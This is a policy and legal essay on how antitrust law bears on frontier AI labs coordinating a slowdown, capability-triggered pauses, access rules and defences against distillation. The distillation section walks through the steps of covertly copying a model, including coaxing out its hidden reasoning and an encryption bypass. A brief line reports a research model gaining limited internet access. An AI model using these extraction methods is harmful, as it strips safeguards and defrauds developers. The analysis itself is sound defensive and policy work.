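- "Democratic coordination" would have frontier companies in democratic countries set common safety standards and limits on the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Limits of this kind would be an output restriction if the companies agreed on them privately. Amodei conceded that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.
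- Global coordination would involve agreements between democratic and authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance. Governments would make these agreements, so they raise questions of diplomacy more than of antitrust.

He also asked for legal relief. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) quotes him as writing that the government need not take part in talks between laboratories but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". That request is narrower than the plan, because a waiver for conversations might let Alder and Birch discuss how fast each is moving, but they could not agree on a limit unless it also covered agreements.

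Private coordination would also provide much less than the extra year or two Amodei hoped for, unless China slowed down as well. He wrote that democratic countries could slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian ones, chiefly China. According to Just Security, Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, testified in 2026 that the American lead over foreign models had shrunk to between four and six months.

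Three of Amodei's rivals replied to his essay the day he published it, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). The essay came out at 10 a.m. Eastern time. About an hour later Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI and had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, quoted it and wrote "Dario is right." At 12:30 p.m. Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, wrote that the essay pointed towards "the right path forward" but that "the details need working through".

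Others were suspicious. The investor and former Trump official David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise the proposal was a bid for favourable regulation or an election stunt. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that every part of the plan would benefit Anthropic. He particularly doubts that embedded evaluators would work. He writes that bank supervisors work because the government requires them, whereas evaluators whom a company invites in may hope it will hire them. This is a real weakness in the plan, because Anthropic could lawfully bring in evaluators without other companies but could also remove them on its own. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

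Two days after the essay, Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation to start work. The next day his policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

### The complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic*

On 18 September four paid subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the plaintiffs as AI users in Florida and California. They want to represent paid subscribers to those services nationwide.

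*Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) describes a lawsuit with a single claim, brought under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, that four direct competitors agreed to slow the improvement of their products. The plaintiffs seek treble damages and an injunction to end the alleged agreement.

The plaintiffs say that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", whereas price-fixing plaintiffs usually have to uncover a secret one. They say Amodei's essay was the offer, and the replies from Musk, Altman and Hassabis were the acceptances. They also cite Altman's remark on 14 September that AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be". They allege that the companies also coordinated less visibly, through the July statement, a working group of company representatives that had met regularly since that month,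 and the weeks of joint work that Lehane confirmed. According to Stan, the plaintiffs have no leaked emails, confidential witnesses or minutes.

The plaintiffs allege a harm they call a quality-adjusted overcharge. A subscriber pays for the company's best models and for continuing improvements. If the companies agree to slow those improvements and the monthly price stays the same, the subscriber gets less for the money.

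The plaintiffs object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". The Associated Press reports that they do not object to a company slowing its own progress for safety, or to companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation or even an antitrust exemption. They also do not claim that the safety fears are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies controlled its safety.

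As of 3 October the plaintiffs had served all four companies, and none had responded. OpenAI's response was due on 14 October and the others' on 15 October. The first case conference, before Magistrate Judge Nathanael Cousins, was scheduled for 23 December. No judge had yet certified a class or ruled on the claim.

### Whether the public replies amount to an agreement

Rivals can reach an agreement without a private conversation. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent one letter to eight film distributors, naming all eight as recipients, and asked them to impose minimum ticket prices and restrict double features. The distributors largely went along, and the Supreme Court inferred that they had conspired with one another. It said that competitors can conspire by accepting an invitation to join a common plan. Amodei's essay resembles the letter in that every recipient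 knew the others were reading it.

The cinema chain had asked for specific prices, but Amodei named no rate of progress, starting date or duration, and he said that the step involving limits would need the government. Hassabis expressly left the details open, and Musk wrote three words. Altman's firmest commitment, by the plaintiffs' own account, was to the first step, embedded evaluators, which does not restrict output. Calling a proposal right expresses an opinion, and a court would need more to treat it as a promise.

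In a more recent case, passengers alleged that the four largest US airlines had agreed to limit the number of seats they flew, relying partly on executives' public remarks about "capacity discipline". A federal judge allowed the case to proceed in 2016, and American Airlines and Southwest later settled for a combined $60 million. So public remarks can support a claim about restricted output. But the passengers could also cite the number of seats the airlines had flown, and the AI subscribers had no comparable record six days after the essay.

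The plaintiffs also rely on the request for a waiver. According to Stan, they say the request shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that OpenAI's refusal to wait shows intent. The first inference is weak, because a company that asks permission may well have held off until it is granted, and a company can ask for clarity about conduct that is probably legal. OpenAI's refusal to wait is better evidence, but Altman, after welcoming consistent federal safety requirements, spoke of starting "the work of providing this confidence", which could have meant joint testing as easily as a joint slowdown. If courts accepted the plaintiffs' reading, company lawyers would have a new reason to advise against asking for guidance in public.

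The private meetings matter most. Under *Twombly*, the plaintiffs must allege facts that make an agreement plausible before they can normally demand the companies' internal documents. In a 2015 case about guitar makers, the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind the California court, held that merely taking part in trade association meetings does not suggest an illegal agreement, even if participants exchange information and advocate strategies. A working group that discussed test methods would probably fall within that ruling, but the plaintiffs would have a much stronger case if its members discussed how long each would hold a model back.

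On the public record alone, the claim looks weak against all four companies and weakest against SpaceXAI. Lehane did not name SpaceXAI among the companies working together, and the plaintiffs do not list its executives as signers of the July statement.

### Whether the law protects appeals to government

Rivals may lobby together, even for a law that would hurt competition. The Supreme Court established this in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), a case about a railway campaign for laws against truckers, and extended it in *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965). The rule almost certainly covers both the request in *Pacing the Frontier* and Amodei's request for a waiver. The plaintiffs accept that companies may ask for regulation or an exemption, which concedes most of this.

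The legal protection for joint lobbying ends when rivals impose the restraint themselves. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington jointly refused new cases until the city raised their fees. Their aim was political, and many people thought the fees disgracefully low, but the Supreme Court held the boycott illegal because the lawyers were using a restraint of trade to get the law they wanted. AI companies would be in a similar position if they jointly slowed development until Congress passed a safety law.

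Protected lobbying can also be used as evidence. In *Pennington* the Court allowed trial judges to admit it where it helps to show the purpose of other conduct. The signatories of the July statement cannot be liable for asking the government to act. But a jury might still hear that they said competitive pressure was why no company would slow down alone, because that pressure gives the companies a motive to agree.

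### Whether anyone has suffered harm

The government can prosecute an agreement before it has any effect, but private plaintiffs seeking damages must show that it injured them. These plaintiffs admit that any slowdown has not yet reached the products they buy. They allege an agreement formed in September 2026 and note that companies take months to develop a model. They argue that the agreement has already changed the companies' incentives to invest and release models, and that a court can order the companies to stop before the harm occurs. The law allows injunctions against threatened losses, so this part of the claim does not require a past injury.

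Damages would be hard to calculate even later. Suppose the companies' next models would be worth $3 a month more to a subscriber, and an agreement delays them by two months. The subscriber loses $6, which trebling would raise to $18 in damages. To recover that, the plaintiffs would have to prove what the improvement was worth and when it would have arrived without the agreement. Nobody outside the companies knows their original schedules well, and the companies often change them for technical reasons. Amodei also wrote that progress would "still seem fast", so subscribers might be claiming that models that improved every few months should have improved faster.

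Companies can also lawfully pause on their own, which makes the proof even harder. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The pause began two days after the lawsuit and would look suspicious without that explanation. But OpenAI had its own reason to stop, and a subscriber could not recover damages for any delay the pause caused.

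An injunction would achieve less than the plaintiffs may hope, because a court could forbid the four companies from coordinating their pace but would be very unlikely to order any of them to develop AI faster.

In September Amodei described the second step of his plan as companies coordinating with one another. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) was describing it as democratic governments and industry working together, and he proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI systems improving themselves. He also reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. The lawsuit may have influenced the new wording, although the legal difficulty he acknowledged in September would be enough to explain it. If Congress set the speed limits, each company would have to obey them whether or not its rivals agreed.

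## Capability thresholds that would trigger a halt

Companies could also agree to stop when a model becomes dangerous enough, without fixing a date or a speed in advance. Many developers already have rules like this for their own models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with published safety policies and identifies capability thresholds as a common element.

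A rule covering several companies requires someone to measure the dangerous ability, someone to set the level that counts as dangerous, and the companies to agree on what each will do when a model reaches that level. Measuring the ability and setting the level raise few concerns under antitrust law, but agreeing on the response does create a problem.

### A cyberattack example

If a safety body is worried about models that can break into computer networks, its engineers can build an imitation company network, decide which tools a model may use and how many attempts it gets, and record how far it penetrates. Alder and Birch can do this together and publish the scores, just as the Forum can with the virology test. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September 2026, calls for common measurements of this general kind.

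The body can also propose a level that counts as dangerous. OpenAI calls its highest level "Critical". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company's Astra model was the first to reach that level in cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. A safety body could publish a similar definition for everyone to use, and the Frontier Model Forum already writes about the frameworks that contain such definitions.

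OpenAI decided on its own how to respond to Astra. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model at the lower "High" level before deploying such a model, and at the Critical level also requires safeguards during development. If the members of a safety body agreed to follow the same rule, their agreement would look like an output restriction, even if they used OpenAI's exact test and definition.

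A shared definition can also carry some legal risk. If Alder and Birch have each published a rule to halt at "critical cyber ability", and a working group then defines that term, their engineers have in effect decided when both companies halt. A court would probably treat this as ordinary standard-setting, since each company could still change its own rule. But a careful lawyer would want the minutes to show that nobody discussed whose next model was about to reach the threshold.

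Even a single company finds it hard to define a threshold. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July includes one for models that automate AI research. A model meets it if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The company also meets it if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and looks likely to accelerate further. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if better algorithms and more computing power normally make training nine times as effective in a year, the doubled rate would make it 81 times as effective (9 × 9). Anthropic revised the threshold in April and again in July, and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Rivals writing a common threshold would have to compare their rates of progress, which are competitively sensitive.

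### Alaga and Schuett's five steps

In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme that includes all three layers. According to Felstead, it has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Each time a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models, and does not publish related research.
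3. Other developers receive notice of the failure and stop work on their own similar models, and they also hold back related research.
4. During the pause, researchers analyse the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place.
5. Developers resume work only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

If Alder's model failed a test on nerve agents, Birch would have to stop work on a similar model even if that model had not failed any test. A broad reading of "similar" could halt most of the industry over one bad result, and a narrow one would let Birch continue with a model that was just as dangerous but built differently.

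The third step does give companies less reason to avoid finding dangers. If only the company that finds a danger has to stop, it has a reason not to look very hard. It loses less by being honest when its closest rivals stop too. But a company far behind the leaders may have no similar model to pause, so it can use the time to catch up. Participation therefore matters most among the companies with the most to lose.

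### Four versions of the scheme

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ mainly in what binds the developers.

In voluntary pausing, developers face public pressure to stop, but no promise or law requires them to. Felstead sees little antitrust risk in this as long as the developers have no understanding with each other, even an implied one. If Alder and Birch paused after each other's failures five times in a row, a plaintiff would probably argue that they had an implied understanding.

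Voluntary pausing is unlikely to last when it becomes expensive. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, called on all laboratories to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but Felstead recalls that no laboratory paused. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI says even its short pause in September came "at a real competitive cost".

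A pausing agreement is a contract among developers that commits them to hiring a third party to run the tests, notifying the other signatories if a model fails, and pausing certain research and development until they meet the safety thresholds. Felstead thinks such an agreement carries a considerable risk of per se condemnation.

This looks like the strongest of the private versions, but American courts generally will not order a company to do what antitrust law forbids. If Birch broke the contract by releasing its model, Alder might have no way to enforce it, and suing would put the agreement in front of a judge.

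In the third version, each developer contracts separately with the same outside auditor, which tests all of their frontier models. Each developer commits to pause if the auditor reports that its own model or another developer's has failed. Felstead thinks this is easier to defend than a direct agreement, particularly if the auditor is independent and the tests leave no room for discretion. But he points out that one company's failure would still suppress another company's output. Separate contracts may not help much, since the film distributors in *Interstate Circuit* had also dealt individually with a single company.

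Felstead also raises the possibility of treating the auditor as a standards organisation, since a federal statute guarantees such organisations the rule of reason for their standards work. That would help less than it seems to, because the statute's definition of a standards organisation excludes the companies that participate in it. The auditor might therefore gain protection that Alder and Birch would not.

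The companies could drop the promise to stop when another company's model fails and still keep much of the benefit. Each would hire the auditor and pause only if its own model failed. If Birch's model had the same dangerous ability as Alder's, the auditor would normally find it, and Birch would stop under its own contract. The public would lose some protection in the weeks before the auditor reached Birch's model. The legal position would be much better, provided no company signed on condition that the others did. The weakness of this arrangement is that any company could let its contract lapse when a rival pulled ahead.

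In the fourth version, a law or regulation requires the pause. Companies have not conspired if they stop because the law requires it, so Felstead calls action by Congress the cleanest solution. It would also be the most durable, since a regulator could demand records and punish violations, and no company could opt out. But a national law might not bind developers abroad, and in June 2026 Felstead saw no sign that such a law was imminent.

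### Why an effective pause is easy to prove in court

Felstead identifies the central difficulty, which is that commitments, notice of failures, verification and consequences for cheating make a pause work better, but a plaintiff can use them to prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are.

Alder won't stop for long unless Birch has committed to stop, and that commitment is itself the agreement a plaintiff would challenge. Birch needs notice when Alder's model fails, but the notice is also evidence that the companies communicate about when to halt. Inspections let each company check that the other has stopped training, but a plaintiff would describe them as rivals monitoring each other's production. Penalties remove the temptation to cheat, and it's hard to explain why companies acting independently would have them.

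Economists expect a successful cartel to have the same features. George Stigler argued in 1964 that a cartel's main problem is detecting members who secretly break the agreement. Judges who have seen price-fixing cases will notice the similarity, even though this arrangement has a different purpose.

A pause might need both penalties and inspections. Suppose Birch could earn an extra $300 million by secretly training through the pause and would have a 50 per cent chance of being caught. On average, Birch would gain by cheating if the penalty were below $600 million. Better verification would allow a smaller penalty, but inspectors would need more access to the companies' plans. An outside inspector could keep most of those plans private by reporting only whether a company had complied, but the reports would still be evidence of an agreement.

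Keeping the terms vague would make the pause easier to break without making it legal under antitrust law. The companies might do better to put all the terms in writing and argue that the pause was narrow, temporary and tied to an objective danger. This could help if the court applied the rule of reason instead of treating the pause as automatically illegal.

### Anthropic's conditions for a verified pause

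A company's own account of what a serious pause would take shows how far it is from anything a safety body could arrange. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in 2026 for the company's Anthropic Institute, deals with recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor. They think it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing down or pausing before that happens, and set several conditions:

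- Multiple well-resourced laboratories at or near the frontier, in multiple countries, would have to take part.
- They would have to agree to stop under the same conditions.
- Each would need to verify that the others had actually stopped.
- The arrangement would have to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates".

Favaro and Clark distinguish verifying a pause from detecting a violation, which is a lower standard. Even detection is difficult, because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and the equipment has many other uses. Anyone who secretly continued could also take the lead. A single company can pause immediately, but Favaro and Clark expect this mainly to change who leads.

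They cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that verification is possible, though they acknowledge that such regimes took decades to build. The United States and the Soviet Union signed that treaty in 1987, and each stationed inspectors outside a missile plant in the other's territory. The comparison also suggests that governments should make the agreement, since the two countries did not leave competing missile manufacturers to negotiate the limits. Antitrust law would not obstruct a similar treaty on AI, whereas laboratories making a private pact across several countries would have to satisfy several competition authorities.

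The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes the idea as "an extremely complex process of AI arms control". Others doubted the company's motives, and Scientific American noted that the essay appeared days after Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public. The timing is a fair reason to suspect the offer to slow down, but it doesn't make the conditions wrong. Because those conditions are so hard to meet, Anthropic could make the offer with little risk of having to slow down.

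### Published promises that depend on rivals

Companies cannot safely promise one another to halt, so they publish their own policies. The three leading developers' policies all take account of what rivals do. A company can say in its policy that it will be more careful if others are, but the Valassis case shows the risk of making this a specific offer to a particular competitor.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before models reached the next danger level. The February 2026 version replaced that commitment with a more conditional one. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while less careful developers continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Its chief science officer,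 Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published with the new policy, points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might do so if rivals did not make similar commitments. A critic on the forum LessWrong replied that moving from an unconditional policy to a conditional one was "of course massive". The critic has the better argument, because a company can escape a conditional promise just by concluding that the conditions are not met, while to escape an unconditional one it has to change the promise publicly and face criticism.

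In its current policy, Anthropic still promises to maintain its existing protections, whatever other companies do, for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to design new weapons, it recommends that the whole industry meet a higher standard, under which even a well-resourced team would be unlikely to steal a model or defeat its safeguards. It does not promise to meet that standard alone.

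An appendix to Anthropic's policy sets out what the company will do in three situations involving competitors. Two of these situations concern "highly capable" models, which the policy links to the threshold for automating AI research.

If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it promises to delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The promise lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", so it applies when delay would harm Anthropic's competitive position least.

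If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model can make a strong argument for safety, it will delay its own models until its precautions match or exceed theirs. Of the commitments in the three policies, this comes closest to a coordinated halt without an agreement. It would not apply if even one of those competitors could not make such an argument, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too.

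In the third situation, a rival has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

These commitments may already matter. In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Anthropic would struggle to show that it had a clear lead, because OpenAI is close behind, or that every competitor was safe. It acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack the information to know which situation applies. Companies avoid telling one another some of what it would need to know, such as how soon a rival will have a comparable model.

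Google's clauses mostly permit less restraint. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April, says that some of the company's precautions will protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". This describes the problem reasonably but doesn't commit Google to anything. A later passage has more practical effect. When Google decides whether a model that has reached a misuse threshold is safe enough to release, it may consider what other publicly available models can do and how well their developers have protected them. Google reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if similar models have few safeguards.

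This reasoning can be sound for a single release, because a would-be poisoner who can already get the same help elsewhere gains little from another source. But if every developer reasons this way, one careless release lowers the standard for all of them, and the danger may remain even if the first company later fixes its model. Google may also accept its security as adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models. Its rules for accepting risk include no corresponding promise to hold a model back because rivals have become more careful.

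OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards", according to AI News' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. As introduced in April 2025, the clause requires OpenAI to confirm that the situation has changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions limit the damage, but the clause only allows OpenAI to loosen its rules, even when rivals have stronger safeguards.

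The clause may not last long. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but by August it was rewriting the framework, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement. Its newer guidelines are stricter in one respect. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. It also concedes that, for some time, the evidence will fall short of what is required in aviation or nuclear power.

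Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then proposed shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, in *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November. Constantin reports that developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold, and that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

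OpenAI suggests perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text, as a common measure. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of ten, and one that always gives it one in five has a perplexity of five, so lower is better. Companies could compare scores on the same text fairly easily, but a general score cannot show whether a model is good at making viruses or breaking into networks. Disclosing an unreleased model's score would also let rivals estimate how strong the next product would be.

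Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Governments could settle those questions by law. If the laboratories settled them among themselves, they would be agreeing to limit the quality of their own products, and a plaintiff could cite the post as an invitation to make that agreement.

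## Prices and terms of access

Of the excluded subjects, price has the best legal justification for being left out, and its exclusion hinders safety work the least. When rivals agree on prices, their customers pay more, and engineers don't need each other's price lists to build a virology test or trace a jailbreak. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, from Senator Adam Schiff's office, describes a July 2026 proposal by members of Congress that would let AI companies coordinate against security threats but still keep price-fixing illegal.

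The ban covers more than agreeing on a specific price. *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations* reports that state attorneys general have urged the federal agencies to warn that the per se rule may apply when competitors use shared pricing algorithms or formulas. Alder and Birch could therefore be liable for agreeing on a formula that turns computing costs into prices, even if their prices differed.

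### Who pays for a safeguard

The hard case is a safeguard that costs money every time somebody uses a model. Suppose Alder and Birch each answer 500 million queries a month, at a cost of 1 cent a query, and charge 1.2 cents. Each earns 0.2 cents a query, or $1 million a month. Alder then adds a filter that checks every question and answer for signs of weapons work, which costs 0.1 cents a query.

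If Alder keeps its price, its profit falls by half, to $500,000. If it raises its price to 1.3 cents, it earns 0.2 cents a query again, but Birch is then about 8 per cent cheaper. Raising the price is still more profitable if Alder loses fewer than half its queries. But many of its customers are software firms that can switch supplier in an afternoon, and nobody filters the queries that move to Birch.

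Alder would therefore like Birch to add the filter and charge the same extra 0.1 cents. Agreeing on the surcharge would be price-fixing, even if it exactly matched the filter's cost. Fuel had become more expensive when British Airways colluded with Virgin Atlantic on fuel surcharges, but in 2007 British Airways still agreed to pay a $300 million American fine for fixing passenger and cargo prices. The Supreme Court has treated even credit terms as part of the price. In *Catalano v. Target Sales* (1980), it condemned beer wholesalers who had agreed only to stop giving retailers short-term credit.

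Sharing the filter is generally lawful. Alder can publish the code, or the two companies can improve it together. If their engineers cut the running cost to 0.02 cents a query, the filter costs each company $100,000 a month instead of $500,000, and a company gains much less by skipping it. Each company still decides alone whether to use the filter and what to charge. One of them might absorb the cost to win customers, which an agreement to pass it on would prevent. The engineers need to discuss what the filter costs to run, but not either company's other costs.

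If both companies promise to run the filter and say nothing about price, their agreement falls somewhere between the two. It raises their costs and probably their prices, but customers get a safer product. A court would probably treat it as a quality standard and judge it under the rule of reason.

A joint surcharge would not solve the problem, because it would bind only the companies that signed. Some customers would switch to Chinese laboratories, which give away models that cost far less to run. A law requiring the filter would raise costs for every company it covered, without any need for them to discuss prices. Keeping prices off the agenda leaves a careful company exposed to undercutting, but cheaper safeguards and regulation are better answers than a price agreement.

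### Rules about who may use a model

Terms of access matter more to safety than prices do, because a model that helps a hospital defend its network may also help a criminal attack one. A developer can check customers' identities, give a model to selected users first, ban accounts, or keep the model's weights private. Anyone who has the weights, which are the numbers set during training, can run the model on their own machines, beyond the developer's control.

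Alder and Birch can write a common method for checking that someone who wants unrestricted help with biology works at a real laboratory. The method could specify which documents to ask for and how often to check again. Each company can then use it, make exceptions or ignore it. The arrangement becomes a group boycott when both companies promise to refuse anyone who fails the check, or when they let one shared checker decide for both. A small biotech firm that the checker wrongly rejected would then lose access to every leading model at once.

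In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court held that the exchange broke antitrust law when it ordered its members to cut their private wires to two Texas securities firms and refused to tell the firms why. An AI access standard would be easier to defend if it had published criteria, an independent checker and a right of appeal. These would help show that the companies were not using the standard against competitors, though they would not guarantee that a court upheld it.

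A joint rule against publishing weights is harder to defend, because some developers compete by giving their weights away. If their rivals agree that nobody may publish the weights of models above a certain level of ability, customers lose a cheap product they can adapt and run themselves. A safety body can describe the dangers of publishing weights and recommend tests to run first, but it takes a legal risk if it has its members promise to keep weights private or presses cloud companies not to host models from developers who publish their weights.

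Companies can also use standards as cover for attacking a competing technology. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court refused antitrust immunity to makers of steel electrical conduit who had packed a standards meeting with new members to keep plastic conduit out of a fire safety code. A rule that every model must run behind its developer's own monitoring system would similarly exclude open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download), whatever the rule's safety merits.

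The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies hope to launch a safety standards body by early 2027 without government oversight. If its standards covered who may use or publish a model, three of the largest sellers would be writing rules that their smaller competitors had to follow.

### How distillation works

Distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", is the access problem that companies most want to solve together. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) uses "adversarial distillation" to mean covert copying, which often breaks the developer's terms of use.

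The copier never needs the teacher's weights. The steps below come from the Forum's brief and from a joint advisory on Chinese copying that three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published in September 2026:

1. The copier obtains access. It buys premium subscriptions in bulk and shares them among its developers, or it goes through cloud providers, resellers that obscure information about the user, and grey-market proxies known as "transfer stations".
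2. It writes prompts aimed at the abilities it wants, such as coding or scientific reasoning.
3. It collects the answers, along with as much as it can get of the reasoning that the model works through first. Developers usually hide this reasoning, so the copier may ask the model to correct or grade another piece of reasoning and explain how it did so.
4. It checks the quality of what it has collected, in case the developer has noticed and begun to send worse answers. If the developer blocks one route, the copier's software switches to another.
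5. It trains the student on the collected material.

A model distilled from another can learn its abilities without its safeguards. The Forum's director bases his case for treating distillation as a security problem mainly on this risk (Meserole 2026, *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*). If whoever trained the copy then publishes its weights, no developer can monitor it for misuse, and users can cheaply train away any remaining refusals.

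Distillation traffic is hard to tell from ordinary use. Senator Adam Schiff's office says Anthropic found that Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges. That is fewer than 700 per account on average, which a busy programmer could easily send. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that, in a campaign OpenAI detected in July 2026, the company saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, an average of four each. The operators copied encrypted reasoning out of one conversation, pasted it into another and asked the model to write it out in plain text. By 28 July, when OpenAI stopped the campaign, it had identified 15,000 suspicious users.

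### What rivals would need to pool

The three agencies write that those who copy models spread their requests across providers so that no provider sees the whole campaign. They say that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, two Chinese developers, each distilled models from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI.

Suppose 120 accounts send similar prompts through one reseller, and 40 of the accounts use Alder, 40 use Birch and 40 use a third laboratory. If each laboratory investigates only clusters of 100 or more accounts, none will investigate. They would find the cluster if they shared their records.

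Just Security cites a list of useful data from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank:

- account indicators, which could include the email addresses or payment details that accounts have in common
- network origins, meaning where on the internet the requests come from
- behavioural patterns, such as accounts that run at full capacity from their first hour
- hashed prompts, which are short codes computed from the text of each prompt

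Two companies can compare hashes to find out whether they received the same prompt without showing each other the text. With the usual methods, this detects only exact copies, because changing one word changes the hash, so a competent copier would vary the wording.

Some of this information is also commercial. A list of suspicious accounts identifies customers, and traffic figures can show how much a large reseller buys from each laboratory. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that works on national security, points out that the agencies' 2014 statement on sharing cyber threats did not cover information that might reveal business details or affect prices. It thinks this gap has made AI companies cautious. The companies could reduce the risk by sending only flagged accounts to an independent body, which would report matches and keep volumes and prices confidential.

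Even then, the Forum could not see everything, because SpaceXAI and the small resellers that carry some of the traffic are not members. The three agencies recommend comparing activity across model developers, cloud platforms and resellers, a much wider group than the Forum's six members.

### Why a joint ban is harder to defend than a warning

Two old Supreme Court cases suggest what the law lets competitors do together. In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), contractors had been ordering more cement than their jobs needed, at prices the makers had guaranteed for those jobs alone. The makers exchanged information about the contracts so that each could refuse deliveries it didn't owe. The Court allowed this because the makers were protecting themselves against fraud and had not agreed on how to treat customers.

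The dressmakers in *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941) went further. They agreed not to supply shops that stocked other firms' cheap copies of their designs. The Court held the boycott illegal, and said it would have been illegal even if every state had treated the copying as a legal wrong. The dressmakers could have sued or lobbied for a law instead of setting up a private system of punishment.

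Distillation resembles both cases. The copiers lie to open accounts, as the contractors lied to claim cement, and they use what they get to make a cheaper rival product. If Alder sends Birch a list of fraudulent accounts and Birch investigates them and closes some, the companies are acting much like the cement makers. If both promise to close every account that either reports, they look more like the dressmakers.

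The companies also have money at stake, which makes it harder to present a joint ban as purely a safety measure. US officials estimate that adversarial distillation costs American AI laboratories billions of dollars a year in lost revenue, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*. The same article cites Stanford University's Alpaca model as an early example of distillation. A ban on all training on another company's outputs could catch academics and American start-ups as well as foreign copiers.

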